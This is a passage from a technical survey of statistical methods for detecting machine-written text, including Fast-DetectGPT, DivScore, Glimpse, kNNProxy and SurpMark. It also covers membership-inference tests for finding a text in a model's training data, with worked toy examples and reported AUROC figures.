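Here j runs over positions and v over the vocabulary, and all probabilities are conditional on the actual text before position j. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood when the tokens are drawn from q. Bao and colleagues first estimated both by sampling 10,000 alternative tokens per position. Computing the exact sums instead gave almost the same accuracy and was about 10% faster.

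If q and p are the same model, the numerator is the text's log-likelihood plus the model's total entropy along the text. Wang and colleagues write it as the expected surprise per token minus the actual surprise per token, times the number of tokens. Binoculars uses the ratio of these two surprise terms, while Fast-DetectGPT uses their difference. The denominator σ contributes little. Wang and colleagues found that dropping it barely changed detection, and Bao and colleagues report a relative gain of 10% from it, or roughly 0.001 in AUROC at the level they had reached.

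Over five runs on news text, DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds (about 22 hours) and Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds. Fast-DetectGPT was about 340 times faster and also more accurate. The table gives AUROCs from Bao and colleagues' experiments, which used the same five source models and 30-token openings as the DetectGPT paper and scored text with the source model.

| Score | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
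|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.945 |
| LRR | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.973 |
| DetectGPT | 0.969 | 0.919 | 0.978 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

Fast-DetectGPT raised the average AUROC from DetectGPT's 0.955 to 0.989. The paper calls this an improvement of "around 75%" because the new method closed about that share of the gap between DetectGPT's average and a perfect AUROC. The gain was largest where DetectGPT had struggled. On Wikipedia paragraphs written by Llama-13B, DetectGPT scored 0.520, which is near chance, and Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.872. Both methods did worse on most source models when a substitute model did the scoring. Fast-DetectGPT is still in use, and *FIBER* (2026) uses the Fast-DetectGPT score as the main signal in a new combined detector.

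### Where zero falls

The toy model from the first section gives its top token a probability of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Its average log-probability per position is −1.040, with a standard deviation of 0.347. For four tokens, μ is −4.159 and σ is 0.693. A text of four top tokens has a log-likelihood of −2.773, so its score is (−2.773 + 4.159)/0.693 = +2.0. The table gives the score of each four-token text and how often three writers would produce it: the model itself, a person who uses the three tokens equally often, and a contract writer who uses the top token 80% of the time.

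| Top tokens in the text | Score | Model | Even-handed writer | Contract writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +2.0 | 6.3% | 1.2% | 41.0% |
| 3 | +1.0 | 25.0% | 9.9% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 0 | 37.5% | 29.6% | 15.4% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 25.0% | 39.5% | 2.6% |
| 0 | −2.0 | 6.3% | 19.8% | 0.2% |
| Average score | | 0 | −0.67 | +1.2 |

The model's own texts average exactly zero in the toy example, and the same is true of the score's numerator in a real model. This corresponds to the Binoculars score of 1 for plain random draws. When p is also the sampling model, Fast-DetectGPT subtracts the average log-probability of a token drawn from p, so each position contributes zero on average to the numerator, whatever came before it. The full score may not average exactly zero, because σ varies from text to text in a real model. For long texts, the full score approaches a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and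 standard deviation 1. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDetectGPT*, prove a version of this result with a central limit theorem for sequences in which each term depends on the earlier ones. They also ran 12 normality tests on scores of model-written text, and only one gave a p-value below 0.05.

The result requires the same model to write the text, score it and propose the alternatives. The model must sample at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, and when scoring it must see everything it saw when writing, including the prompt. Lower temperatures and truncated sampling favour likely tokens, which raises the scores of machine text above zero. Other settings can reverse the signal. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports AUROCs falling from near-perfect to near zero when only the penalty on repeated words changed.

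A positive score is therefore not evidence that a model wrote the text, if the model's output is plainly sampled. Detection works only if human text averages below zero, which happens when people choose words with a lower average log-probability than the model's own samples would have. The even-handed writer's text meets this condition. Its average score is only slightly below zero at four tokens, but the gap grows with the square root of the length, and the average reaches −3.3 at 100 tokens. The contract writer's text averages +6 at the same length, so a detector that flags high scores would flag nearly every contract and rate the model's own text as more likely to be human.

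Training also makes the condition harder to meet. A language model can in effect scale its logits up or down as it trains. At the scale that best fits the training text, the average log-probability of the actual next token equals the average expected under the model's own distribution. Human text of the kind the model trained on would then have an average score of about zero, as the model's own samples do. A gap between human text and samples appears when the model fits the human text less well, as with new writing or an unfamiliar genre.

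Bao and colleagues' experiments loosely fit this account. GPT-2, which was not trained on Wikipedia, is the easiest to detect on Wikipedia paragraphs, at 0.999, while Llama-13B, which was trained on Wikipedia, falls to 0.872. GPT-J was also trained on Wikipedia and still gets 0.985, so exposure cannot be the whole explanation. Llama is also the stronger model, which may make it harder to detect.

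The zero result also seems to conflict with a figure in the Fast-DetectGPT paper, in which machine text scores around 3 and human text around 0. Plain samples cannot average 3 if their own source model proposes the alternatives, but they could if a different model does. Suppose a sampling model in the toy world proposes the three tokens equally often, as the even-handed writer does. That writer now averages zero, and the toy model's own texts average +3 at 72 tokens. Both averages are higher than before, but the distance between them is about the same. Sampling that favours likely tokens would also raise the machine scores.

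The choice of sampling model affects accuracy as well as where the score's zero point falls. In a comparison of three source models, using GPT-J to propose the alternatives raised the average AUROC from 0.9925 to 0.9945. Using GPT-2 to propose them lowered the AUROC on GPT-J's Wikipedia paragraphs from 0.985 to 0.879.

DetectGPT's rewrites have the same dependence. If a perfect refiller filled each blank exactly as the source model would, given all the surrounding words, its rewrites of plainly sampled text would themselves be plain samples from the source model. They would be no less probable on average, so d would average zero. Random samples from a model therefore do not, in general, sit at peaks of probability, and the drop that Mitchell and colleagues measured for machine text comes from T5 choosing words differently from the source model.

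The last condition fails when the prompt is missing. Wang and colleagues compared text that the instruction-tuned model OLMo-3.1-32B wrote with and without an instruction, and scored it with other models. The instruction barely changed the text's actual surprise but lowered its expected surprise, so the numerator shrank and the scores of the machine text moved closer to those of human text.

### AdaDetectGPT: learning which probabilities matter

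Zhou and colleagues replace the log-probability in the Fast-DetectGPT formula with w(log p), where the witness function w is a curve fitted to data. They build the curve from smooth functions called B-splines and choose the combination that best separates human passages from passages the model has rewritten. Fitting takes about a minute but requires example texts, so the method is not strictly zero-shot.

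Their argument for doing this uses an imaginary kingdom whose people speak only in 1s and 0s. Impostors say 1 with a fixed probability q(1). If q(1) is close to one half, both tokens have nearly the same log-probability, so the average log-probability gap between impostors and real citizens almost vanishes, however differently the citizens talk, but a suitable w restores it.

The example is weaker evidence than it seems because it concerns only the numerator. When q(1) is 0.51 and citizens say 1 nine times in ten, the gap is just 0.016 per token, but the score divides this by a standard deviation that is also small, 0.020. With only two tokens, any w that ranks them in the same order gives exactly the same normalised score.

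Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a writer uses the top token 63.3% of the time, the bottom one 36.7% of the time and the middle one never. The writer's average surprise is 1.03, the same as the model's entropy, so Fast-DetectGPT gives the writer an expected score of zero, the same as the model's. But the model would produce 20 tokens without the middle one less than once in a thousand tries, so such a run would be strong evidence that the text came from another source. A witness function with a value of 1 at the middle probability and 0 elsewhere would average 0.3 per token for the model and 0 for the writer.

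Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a harder task than Bao and colleagues had, using longer human openings of 120 tokens. When five older source models scored their own text, the average AUROC rose from 0.801 to 0.838 on news, from 0.857 to 0.886 on Wikipedia paragraphs and from 0.889 to 0.923 on stories. The reported gains of up to 37% are again measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. Text from Qwen2.5 was much harder to detect, and even the fitted score reached an AUROC of only 0.604 on its Wikipedia paragraphs. For text from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which a substitute model had to score, the average gains were between 0.001 and 0.004. In a 2026 paper, Zhou and colleagues concluded that a witness function of this kind, which uses only one number per token, does not improve accuracy substantially.

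The zero result also lets AdaDetectGPT set a threshold without machine examples. Scores of the model's own texts are roughly standard normal, so a cut-off of −1.645 should miss about 5% of those texts. The same cut-off misses 6.3% in the toy model, where four-token texts are far too short for the approximation. The guarantee covers only missed machine texts. The share of human texts wrongly flagged depends on how the person writes. At 100 tokens, the test would flag about 4% of the even-handed writer's texts and practically all of the contract writer's. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that neither Fast-DetectGPT nor AdaDetectGPT controls this false-positive rate.

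### Lastde++: adding the order of the tokens

A witness function still treats each token separately. Xu and colleagues kept the log-probabilities unchanged and added information about their order. They assumed that human text is more uneven than generated text, which is also the assumption behind the burstiness scores. Their basic score, Lastde, divides the text's average log-probability by a measure of how much the log-probabilities fluctuate.

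To compute the measure, the program slides a window along the sequence, three tokens wide by default, and records how similar each window is to the next. It sorts the similarities into narrow bins and takes the entropy of the histogram. The entropy is zero for a steady sequence, whose similarities all fall in one bin, and higher for an erratic one. The program repeats this on smoothed copies of the sequence, averaged over two tokens, then three, and so on. The denominator is the standard deviation of the entropies across these copies.

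Lastde++ then normalizes this score the way Fast-DetectGPT normalizes log-likelihood. It draws 100 alternative versions of the text from the scoring model's one-pass predictions and computes Lastde for each. It then subtracts the mean of these scores from the original text's score and divides by their standard deviation. It has to draw samples because the fluctuation measure depends on neighbouring tokens jointly, so it cannot be split into a sum over positions. For the same reason, the proof that the model's own text has an average score of zero does not apply to Lastde++.

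The improvement depended on how much room Fast-DetectGPT had left. The table gives average AUROCs over 12 source models.

| Scoring model | Fast-DetectGPT | Lastde | Lastde++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| GPT-J as a substitute | 0.857 | 0.864 | 0.915 |

With the source model as scorer, the largest gains were about 0.03 each, on the two 13-billion-parameter Llama models, and there was none on Llama-3-8B, where Fast-DetectGPT already scored 0.999. With GPT-J as the scorer, the average gain was larger but similarly uneven. On text from GPT-4 Turbo, the only closed model in that comparison, Lastde++ scored 0.8821 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.8818, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 150 human texts per dataset. Text length also matters, because a short text leaves little room for smoothing at many scales. On GPT-4 Turbo's news articles, both Lastde scores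 clearly outperformed comparable methods only beyond about 120 words.

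## Scoring with a substitute model when the source is unknown

Curvature scores are less accurate when a model other than the source computes them. Fast-DetectGPT, for example, lost accuracy when GPT-J did the scoring in place of 12 source models. A substitute's score depends on whether a machine wrote the text and on how closely the source model's word choices match the substitute's. A machine-written text can therefore get a human-looking score just because its source's word choices differ from the substitute's.

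### What a mismatch adds to the score

The average surprise of a long text under a scoring model S is the cross-entropy, which is the sum of the writer's own entropy and the extra surprise that arises because S assigns different probabilities than the writer does. This extra surprise is called the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is written D(W‖S) for a writer W, and it is zero only when W and S assign the same probabilities.

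average surprise of W's text under S = entropy(W) + D(W‖S)

A perplexity test works only if human text is more surprising than machine text. For a human writer H and a source model M, the average gap is

gap = [D(H‖S) − D(M‖S)] + [entropy(H) − entropy(M)]

If the source scores its own text, D(M‖S) is zero. With any other scoring model it is positive and counts against detection.

Suppose a substitute model gives probability 0.5 to the second token, whereas the toy model gives it to the first. The table shows how this changes the scores of the toy model's own text and of text by the two invented human writers, in nats per token. As before, the contract writer uses the first token 80% of the time.

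| Writer | Entropy | KL divergence, source scoring | Average surprise, source scoring | KL divergence, substitute scoring | Average surprise, substitute scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 1.040 | 0 | 1.040 | 0.173 | 1.213 |
| Even-handed writer | 1.099 | 0.057 | 1.155 | 0.057 | 1.155 |
| Contract writer | 0.639 | 0.193 | 0.832 | 0.678 | 1.317 |

With the source model as scorer, the even-handed writer's text is 0.115 nats more surprising than the model's. With the substitute, it is 0.058 nats less surprising, so a perplexity test would tend to flag the writer's text instead of the model's. A substitute can also help. Contracts are more predictable than the model's text under the source but less predictable under the substitute, and the test relies on human text being less predictable.

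### The DivScore theorem

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, turn this dependence into a theorem about AUROC. It covers any score that only rises, or only falls, as the text's likelihood under the scoring model increases. That includes perplexity but not Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT, which also use the expected surprise. According to the theorem, AUROC rises with

δ = D(H‖S) − D(M‖S)

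which is the first bracket of the gap. (The paper's formula has the source and scoring models the other way round, but the proof makes sense only in this order.)

The proof assumes that the scores of human texts and of machine texts each follow a normal distribution. AUROC then has an exact formula:

AUROC = Φ( (μ_H − μ_M) / √(σ_H² + σ_M²) )

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's scores, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Chen and colleagues write each mean as an entropy plus a KL divergence and then replace μ_H − μ_M with δ. This drops the difference between the entropies, which can give the gap between the means the wrong sign. When the toy model scores the contract writer, δ is +0.193, which implies an AUROC above 0.5, but the actual gap is −0.208 because the contract writer's entropy is low. The theorem is therefore reliable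 only when people and the source model are about equally unpredictable.

In the paper's experiments, detection varied widely with the source even when the scoring model and the genre stayed the same. Four models continued Australian legal documents from the first third of each, and Mistral-7B scored the continuations and the human originals. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.938 on DeepSeek-V3's text, 0.704 on DeepSeek-R1's, 0.473 on o3-mini's and 0.323 on GPT-4o's. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.983 on DeepSeek-V3's text and 0.385, worse than chance, on GPT-4o's. An investigator who did not know the source could not tell which of these figures applied.

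The theorem suggests moving S closer to M without moving it closer to H. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on medical and legal answers written by DeepSeek-R1, then computed a ratio similar to the Binoculars score from the adapted and original models. Average AUROC was 7.1% higher than without adaptation and 18.6% higher than after fine-tuning on human writing from the same fields. Adapting to human text was thus worse than not adapting, which fits the theorem. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector identified 89.9% of DeepSeek-R1's legal texts, 69.6% of GPT-4o's and 42.8% of o3-mini's, so it still worked best on the model that supplied the training text.

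### Small models as substitutes

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that smaller models are better substitutes for an unknown strong model than larger ones. They used the term self-detection for a model scoring its own text and cross-detection for a model scoring another's. They tested 23 scoring models, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on text from 15 generators that included GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Each generator continued the first 20 tokens of human texts, either Wikipedia paragraphs or stories. They scored the texts with DetectGPT's method, which compares a text with its rewrites.

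OPT-125M reached an AUROC of 0.81 on ChatGPT text, while OPT-6.7B, which is more than 50 times larger, reached only 0.58. Averaged over the generators, OPT-125M came within 0.07 of self-detection, where the generator scores its own text. Pythia-160M came within 0.05 at checkpoints saved after 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Family and training data mattered less than size. On text from OPT-6.7B, which detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91, other OPT models reached 0.87 to 0.89, GPT-Neo-125M reached 0.86 and a GPT-2 model of similar size reached 0.84.

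Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this to how well each model fits human writing. OPT-6.7B fits it well, so it scored human text about as high as most other models' text, or higher. OPT-125M fits it poorly, and it scored text from generators of its own size or larger clearly above human text. They suggest that partly trained models behave like OPT-125M because they have not yet fitted their training data closely. In the terms of the theorem, small and partly trained models have a large D(H‖S), which can outweigh a fairly large D(M‖S).

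### Whether newer models bear this out

*Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) added GPT-4 as a generator and compared several scores. With the curvature score, OPT-125M again did much better than OPT-6.7B, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.71 on GPT-4 text. Its advantage was smaller with average rank, at 0.81 against 0.76 on GPT-4 text and 0.77 against 0.74 on ChatGPT text. With plain log-likelihood, the two models did the same, reaching 0.94 on both GPT-4 and ChatGPT text.

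Large models still failed on text from smaller ones. With log-likelihood, OPT-6.7B reached only 0.40 on OPT-125M's text. These cases strongly affect the averages, because 13 of the 16 generators in the 2024 comparison had 6.7 billion parameters or fewer. An investigator today is unlikely to encounter text from most of them.

*Glimpse* disputes the finding. Its experiments used OpenAI models of increasing strength to score text from five proprietary models with Fast-DetectGPT. The average AUROC rose from 0.919 with Babbage (1.3 billion parameters) to 0.937 with Davinci (175 billion), 0.954 with GPT-3.5 and 0.955 with GPT-4. But Babbage did best at false positive rates below 0.1%. Newer open-weight models also did worse than older ones. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.906 with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, both from 2021, but 0.787 with Llama-3-8B, 0.746 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.679 with Phi-2.

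Substitute models with the same number of parameters can still differ in detection performance. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base models for their own detector. Average AUROC was 0.836 with Falcon-7B and 0.953 with its instruction-tuned version.

Choosing a small model is therefore not a safe rule for newer text. A better language model is still not necessarily a better substitute, so candidates have to be tried on text from known sources. In 2024 Mireshghallah and colleagues again found that partly trained Pythia models did better than fully trained ones. The experiments with Glimpse and kNNProxy used only fully trained models, so they do not test this finding.

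### Recognising every model or one model

In the 2024 comparison by Mireshghallah and colleagues, OPT-125M's AUROC with the curvature score was between 0.82 and 1.00 for all 16 generators. It is therefore useful for detecting machine-generated text, but it can hardly identify the source, because text from GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-2 all scores high. OPT-6.7B reached 0.93 on its own text and no more than 0.72 on any other model's, with only 0.15 on text from DistilGPT-2, a very small model. A high score from OPT-6.7B would therefore be some evidence that it was the source, but text with a low score could come from a person or almost any other model.

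The theorem suggests the same trade-off. A universal substitute needs a D(M‖S) that is small compared with D(H‖S) for every source M, but if all sources are equally close to the substitute, the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Moving a substitute closer to one source makes it more specific to that source and may reduce accuracy on others.

### Glimpse: rebuilding the missing probabilities

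Scoring with a strong commercial model can reduce the mismatch, since people often use such models to write, but their interfaces return only part of the distribution over next tokens. *Glimpse* requires the probability of each token in the text and of a few top candidates at each position, five by default.

The interface supplies the exact log-probability of each actual token, but not the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary, which Fast-DetectGPT also needs. The mean and standard deviation don't depend on which word has which probability, so it is enough to estimate how quickly the probabilities fall after the top few.

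Under the simplest of the paper's three rules, each token the interface leaves out gets a fixed fraction λ of the probability of the token ranked just above it, with λ set so that all the probabilities sum to one. If the interface returns 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11 for the top three tokens, 0.28 is left for the rest. λ is then 0.718, so the fourth token gets 0.079 and the fifth gets 0.057. The expected surprise is 1.90 nats, twice what the top three tokens contribute. In the paper's tests, giving the lower ranks zero probability reduced GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

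One of the other two rules uses Zipf's law, which describes how word frequency falls with rank, and the other uses a small neural network. The network came closest to the true distribution and the fixed-fraction rule was furthest from it, but all three detected machine text about equally well.

Glimpse can be used without knowing the source model. With GPT-3.5 as the substitute, it reached an AUROC of 0.958 on text from Claude 3 Sonnet, 0.969 on Claude 3 Opus and 0.924 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The GPT-J and GPT-Neo pair reached 0.926, 0.947 and 0.807 on the same texts.

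The method does need an interface that returns probabilities for text the user supplies, and the provider can withdraw this at any time. Wong and colleagues report that GPT-4's interface no longer returns the top probabilities, so they ran Glimpse with the older Davinci-002 for their full comparison. The investigator also has to send every text under test to an outside company. (Asking a frontier model outright whether a machine wrote a text requires no probabilities, and the section on attribution covers it.)

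### kNNProxy: correcting a substitute by retrieval

kNNProxy, the method of Wong and colleagues, runs offline and leaves the substitute's parameters unchanged. Instead, it corrects the substitute's predictions with examples of machine text:

1. Collect text from a model that resembles the likely source, either by querying it or from an existing dataset.
2. At each position in this collection, store the substitute's internal representation of the preceding words together with the token that came next.
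3. At each position in the text under test, find the stored contexts with the most similar representations. Turn their next tokens into a probability distribution, with closer contexts counting for more.
4. Mix this distribution with the substitute's own prediction and pass the result to Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars.

If the substitute model gives a word a probability of 0.10 and the retrieved contexts give it 0.50, an equal mix gives 0.30. In practice, the program sets the weights separately for each token and gives retrieval more weight where the stored contexts match closely.

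Wong and colleagues justify this with a bound on the distance between the retrieved distribution and the source's. One term of the bound grows with the distance to the retrieved contexts, and another shrinks as the number of contexts grows. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,024 equally weighted neighbours and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 4,200, although the distance between the two distributions can never exceed 2. Support for the method therefore has to come from its results.

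The main test used text from eight proprietary models and about six million stored contexts from GPT-4 conversations. The comparison included DALD, which fine-tunes the substitute on text from a stronger model.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC on one source |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.893 | 0.807 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Fast-DetectGPT with DALD | 0.923 | 0.811 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Glimpse | 0.930 | 0.845 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
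| Fast-DetectGPT with kNNProxy | 0.954 | 0.890 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Binoculars | 0.974 | 0.920 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Binoculars with DALD | 0.866 | 0.689 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Binoculars with kNNProxy | 0.990 | 0.975 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The paper's reported gain of 6.45% over earlier alignment methods compares the last row with Glimpse, which ran on Fast-DetectGPT. When both methods use Fast-DetectGPT, kNNProxy reaches 0.954 and Glimpse 0.930. Binoculars without any alignment beat every version of Fast-DetectGPT, so on these texts the choice of score mattered more than aligning the substitute with the source. Some of kNNProxy's gain also comes from a step unrelated to retrieval, which puts a floor under each token's log-likelihood so that a few very unlikely words cannot dominate the score. In one experiment, this raised AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943.

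Wong and colleagues also built the collection from one of four models and tested the detector on the other three, on text that included paraphrased and altered samples. They reported the F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. Binoculars averaged 0.737 alone and 0.906 with kNNProxy. With kNNProxy, it scored at least 0.95 on text from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, whichever other model supplied the collection, but only 0.679 to 0.759 on text from Claude Instant.

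The collection may not work by imitating the source. A collection of Claude text gave an AUROC of 0.916 on Claude 3 Sonnet, while a collection of GPT-4 text gave 0.966. This could be because the collections differed in size, which strongly affects the method, or because retrieval mostly makes the substitute more like chat models in general. If the second explanation is right, kNNProxy might still help when the source is unknown. The same paper also uses separate collections to identify the source, which is a form of attribution.

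### SurpMark: comparing patterns of surprise

A substitute's bias would matter less if it affected both sides of a comparison. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) uses one substitute to score the text under test and two fixed collections, one human-written and one machine-written. Its detector, SurpMark, first groups the tokens' surprisals into a few levels, usually six or seven, with k-means clustering. For each collection and for the text under test, it then counts how often each level follows each other level and stores the proportions in a transition matrix.

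The invented texts with surprisals of 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 6 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6 differ in their transitions between low and high surprisal. The first text returns to low after its first high token, while the second stays high. Chen and Khisti found that the first pattern is more common in machine text, where a very predictable token tends to follow a surprising one.

SurpMark compares two matrices by their generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes a weighted average of the matrices, then adds up the KL divergences from each matrix to that average, using the same weights. The score is the text's divergence from the machine collection minus its divergence from the human one, so a low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. If each level depends only on the one before it, the score equals a log-likelihood ratio divided by the length of the text. SurpMark estimates both likelihoods in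 the ideal test from collections of text, but only for the sequence of levels, not for the words.

With GPT-2 Large as the default substitute, the older scores did no better than chance on text from GPT-5-Chat. Log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.496, Binoculars 0.497 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.434, though Binoculars might have done better with its usual Falcon models. SurpMark, with seven levels, reached 0.813. It averaged 0.783 over GPT-5-Chat, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, against 0.696 for the next-best method. Its lead was smaller on nine open-weight sources, where it averaged about 0.912 and Lastde++ averaged 0.900.

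These figures do not apply when the source is unknown. For the main tests, Chen and Khisti built the machine collection from 300 texts in the same genre as the test texts and written by the same model. An investigator could do this only with a suspected source they could query.

Another test of SurpMark used text from four generators in each genre. AUROC was 0.867 on scientific abstracts, 0.813 on stories and 0.902 on reviews, and SurpMark detected 50% to 63% of machine texts at a 5% false positive rate. Taking the collections from a different genre lowered AUROC by at most 0.05. But the collections and the test texts came from the same benchmark and the same four generators, so this result shows how SurpMark performs on an unfamiliar genre, not on an unfamiliar model.

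Chen and Khisti warn that texts in the human collection may have smoother sequences of surprise if the substitute saw them in training, which would make them look more machine-like and could increase false positives.

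## Membership inference: the same scores used for a different question

Training on a text changes how a model scores it. Chen and Khisti warn about this effect, but researchers who study membership inference use it to find, for example, private records, copyrighted articles or benchmark questions in a model's training data. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, cite the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft as a case where a publisher would want such a test.

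In membership inference, the scoring model is the model under suspicion. Another model can't replace it, because that model's probabilities depend on its own training data. Texts in the suspect model's training data are called members, and all others are non-members.

### From a loss threshold to Min-K%++

The simplest test, the loss threshold, classifies a text as a member if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, so this is the perplexity detector applied to a different question. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) explains why the test often fails. Models give high probabilities to short, simple or repetitive sentences whether or not they trained on them, and this effect is much larger than the increase from training. The loss threshold is therefore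 better at recognising non-members than members.

Later tests adjust the loss for the difficulty of the text. The reference-model ratio compares the text's likelihood under the suspected model with its likelihood under a second model that did not train on it. If the loss is 1.2 under the suspected model and 2.0 under the reference model, the suspected model predicts the text unusually well. If both losses are 1.2, the text is easy to predict. The zlib ratio replaces the reference model with zlib, a compression program, and divides the text's negative log-likelihood by its compressed size. Repetitive text has a small compressed size, which raises the ratio and offsets the low loss.

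Mattern and colleagues introduced the neighbourhood comparison, which compares a text with altered copies of itself. BERT, a model that predicts missing words, makes the copies by replacing one word at a time, and the suspected model scores the 100 most suitable ones. Hiding the word completely could let BERT turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad", so the method blurs BERT's internal representation of the word instead. If the original is much more probable than its copies, Mattern and colleagues take this as a sign that the suspected model was trained on it.

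In one experiment, the smallest GPT-2 was fine-tuned on half of each of three text collections, and several methods were used to identify the texts in that half. On news summaries, at a 1% false positive rate, the loss threshold found 3.5% of members and the neighbourhood comparison found 8.3%. The reference-model ratio found 4.2% with ordinary GPT-2 as the reference and 18.9% with a reference model trained on other summaries from the same collection, but an outsider would rarely have such data. On Wikipedia excerpts, the loss threshold found 1.06% of members, about as many as random flagging would, and the neighbourhood comparison found 2.3%.

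Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens, where K is often 20. It assumes that a model assigns very low probabilities to fewer tokens in text it trained on than in other text. Suppose two ten-token texts both have an average log-probability of −1.0. In the first, every token has a log-probability of −1.0. In the second, eight tokens add up to −2.0 and the other two have −3.0 and −5.0. The Min-20% scores are −1.0 and −4.0, so the first text looks more like training data.

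Min-K%++ standardises each log-probability, then averages the lowest K% of the results. The table lists these tests alongside the detectors. log p(x) is the log-likelihood of the text under the scoring model, log r(x) is its log-likelihood under a reference model, x̃ is an altered copy of the text and n is the number of tokens. As in Fast-DetectGPT, μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability of a token drawn from the model at position j.

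| Test | Built for | Score | Value that points to a member or a machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Both | −log p(x) / n | Low |
| Reference-model ratio | Membership | log p(x) − log r(x) | High |
| Zlib ratio | Membership | −log p(x) / compressed size of x | Low |
| Binoculars | Detection | −log p(x) / expected surprise if r chose the tokens | Low |
| Neighbourhood comparison | Membership | log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)] | High |
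| DetectGPT, before scaling | Detection | log p(x) − E[log p(x̃)] | High |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Detection | Σ(log p(xⱼ) − μⱼ) / √(Σσⱼ²) | High |
| Min-K% | Membership | Average of the lowest K% of log p(xⱼ) | High |
| Min-K%++ | Membership | Average of the lowest K% of (log p(xⱼ) − μⱼ)/σⱼ | High |

Min-K%++ and Fast-DetectGPT make the same adjustment for how predictable each position is. Fast-DetectGPT applies it to the whole text, while Min-K%++ applies it token by token and ignores most of the text.

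### One ideal statistic for both questions

Koike and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratio from the first section, P_M(x)/P_H(x), is the best statistic for both detection and membership inference. They write P_Q for the human distribution. For detection, the result follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Membership takes more work because the hypotheses are about the model. Under one, the model trained on N random human texts. Under the other, x was one of the N texts and the other N − 1 were random. The proof has three steps:

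1. Assume that the model has unlimited capacity and fits its training data perfectly. The probability it gives a text is then the text's share of the training set, so P_M(x) = k/N if the set contains k copies of x.
2. For a given k, the rest of the training set has the same distribution under both hypotheses. All the evidence about membership is therefore in k, and so in P_M(x).
3. Compare how probable k copies are under each hypothesis. If x is there only by chance, k follows a binomial distribution with N draws, each with probability P_H(x). If x was included on purpose, k is one plus a binomial with N − 1 draws. Dividing the second probability by the first gives k/(N·P_H(x)), which equals P_M(x)/P_H(x).

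The denominator N·P_H(x) is the number of copies of x expected by chance. In a training set of a million texts, a stock notice that makes up three in every million human texts is expected to appear three times. If it does, the ratio is 1 and there is no evidence either way. If a private letter with a probability of one in a trillion appears once, the ratio is a million.

A model that met these assumptions would give zero probability to every text outside its training set, so it could write only exact copies of the texts in it. Every machine-written text would then also be a member of the training set, and the two questions would be nearly the same.

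Real models have limited capacity and give some probability to texts outside their training data, based on similar texts in it. A high P_M(x) may therefore come from paraphrases or texts of the same kind, so it doesn't show how many copies of x were in the training data. Developers also usually train language models in a single pass over the data, so one text may have little effect on the model. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may do better than P_M(x) under these conditions. The detection half of the proof needs none of these assumptions.

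Koike and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the test's accuracy can exceed the 50% of random guessing: √(D/8), where D is the KL divergence D(H‖M) for the whole text. The limit is of little use for long texts, because once D passes 2 nats it exceeds 50 percentage points, the largest improvement any test can make. For the toy model and the even-handed writer, this happens after about 35 tokens.

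### Similar rankings, very different success

If good methods for both tasks approximate the same ratio, a method that does well on one should do well on the other. Koike and colleagues tested this with MINT, an evaluation suite they built that implements 15 methods from the two fields. (The paper names 16, but the neighbourhood comparison and DetectGPT ran with the same settings and gave identical results.)

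The membership experiments used MIMIR, a benchmark based on the Pile, a public training collection. Members came from the Pile's training set. Non-members came from its test set, after a filter removed texts that shared sequences of 13 tokens with the training data. The experiments tested five Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on five kinds of prose. For detection, three open-weight models scored their own text from eight genres of the RAID benchmark.

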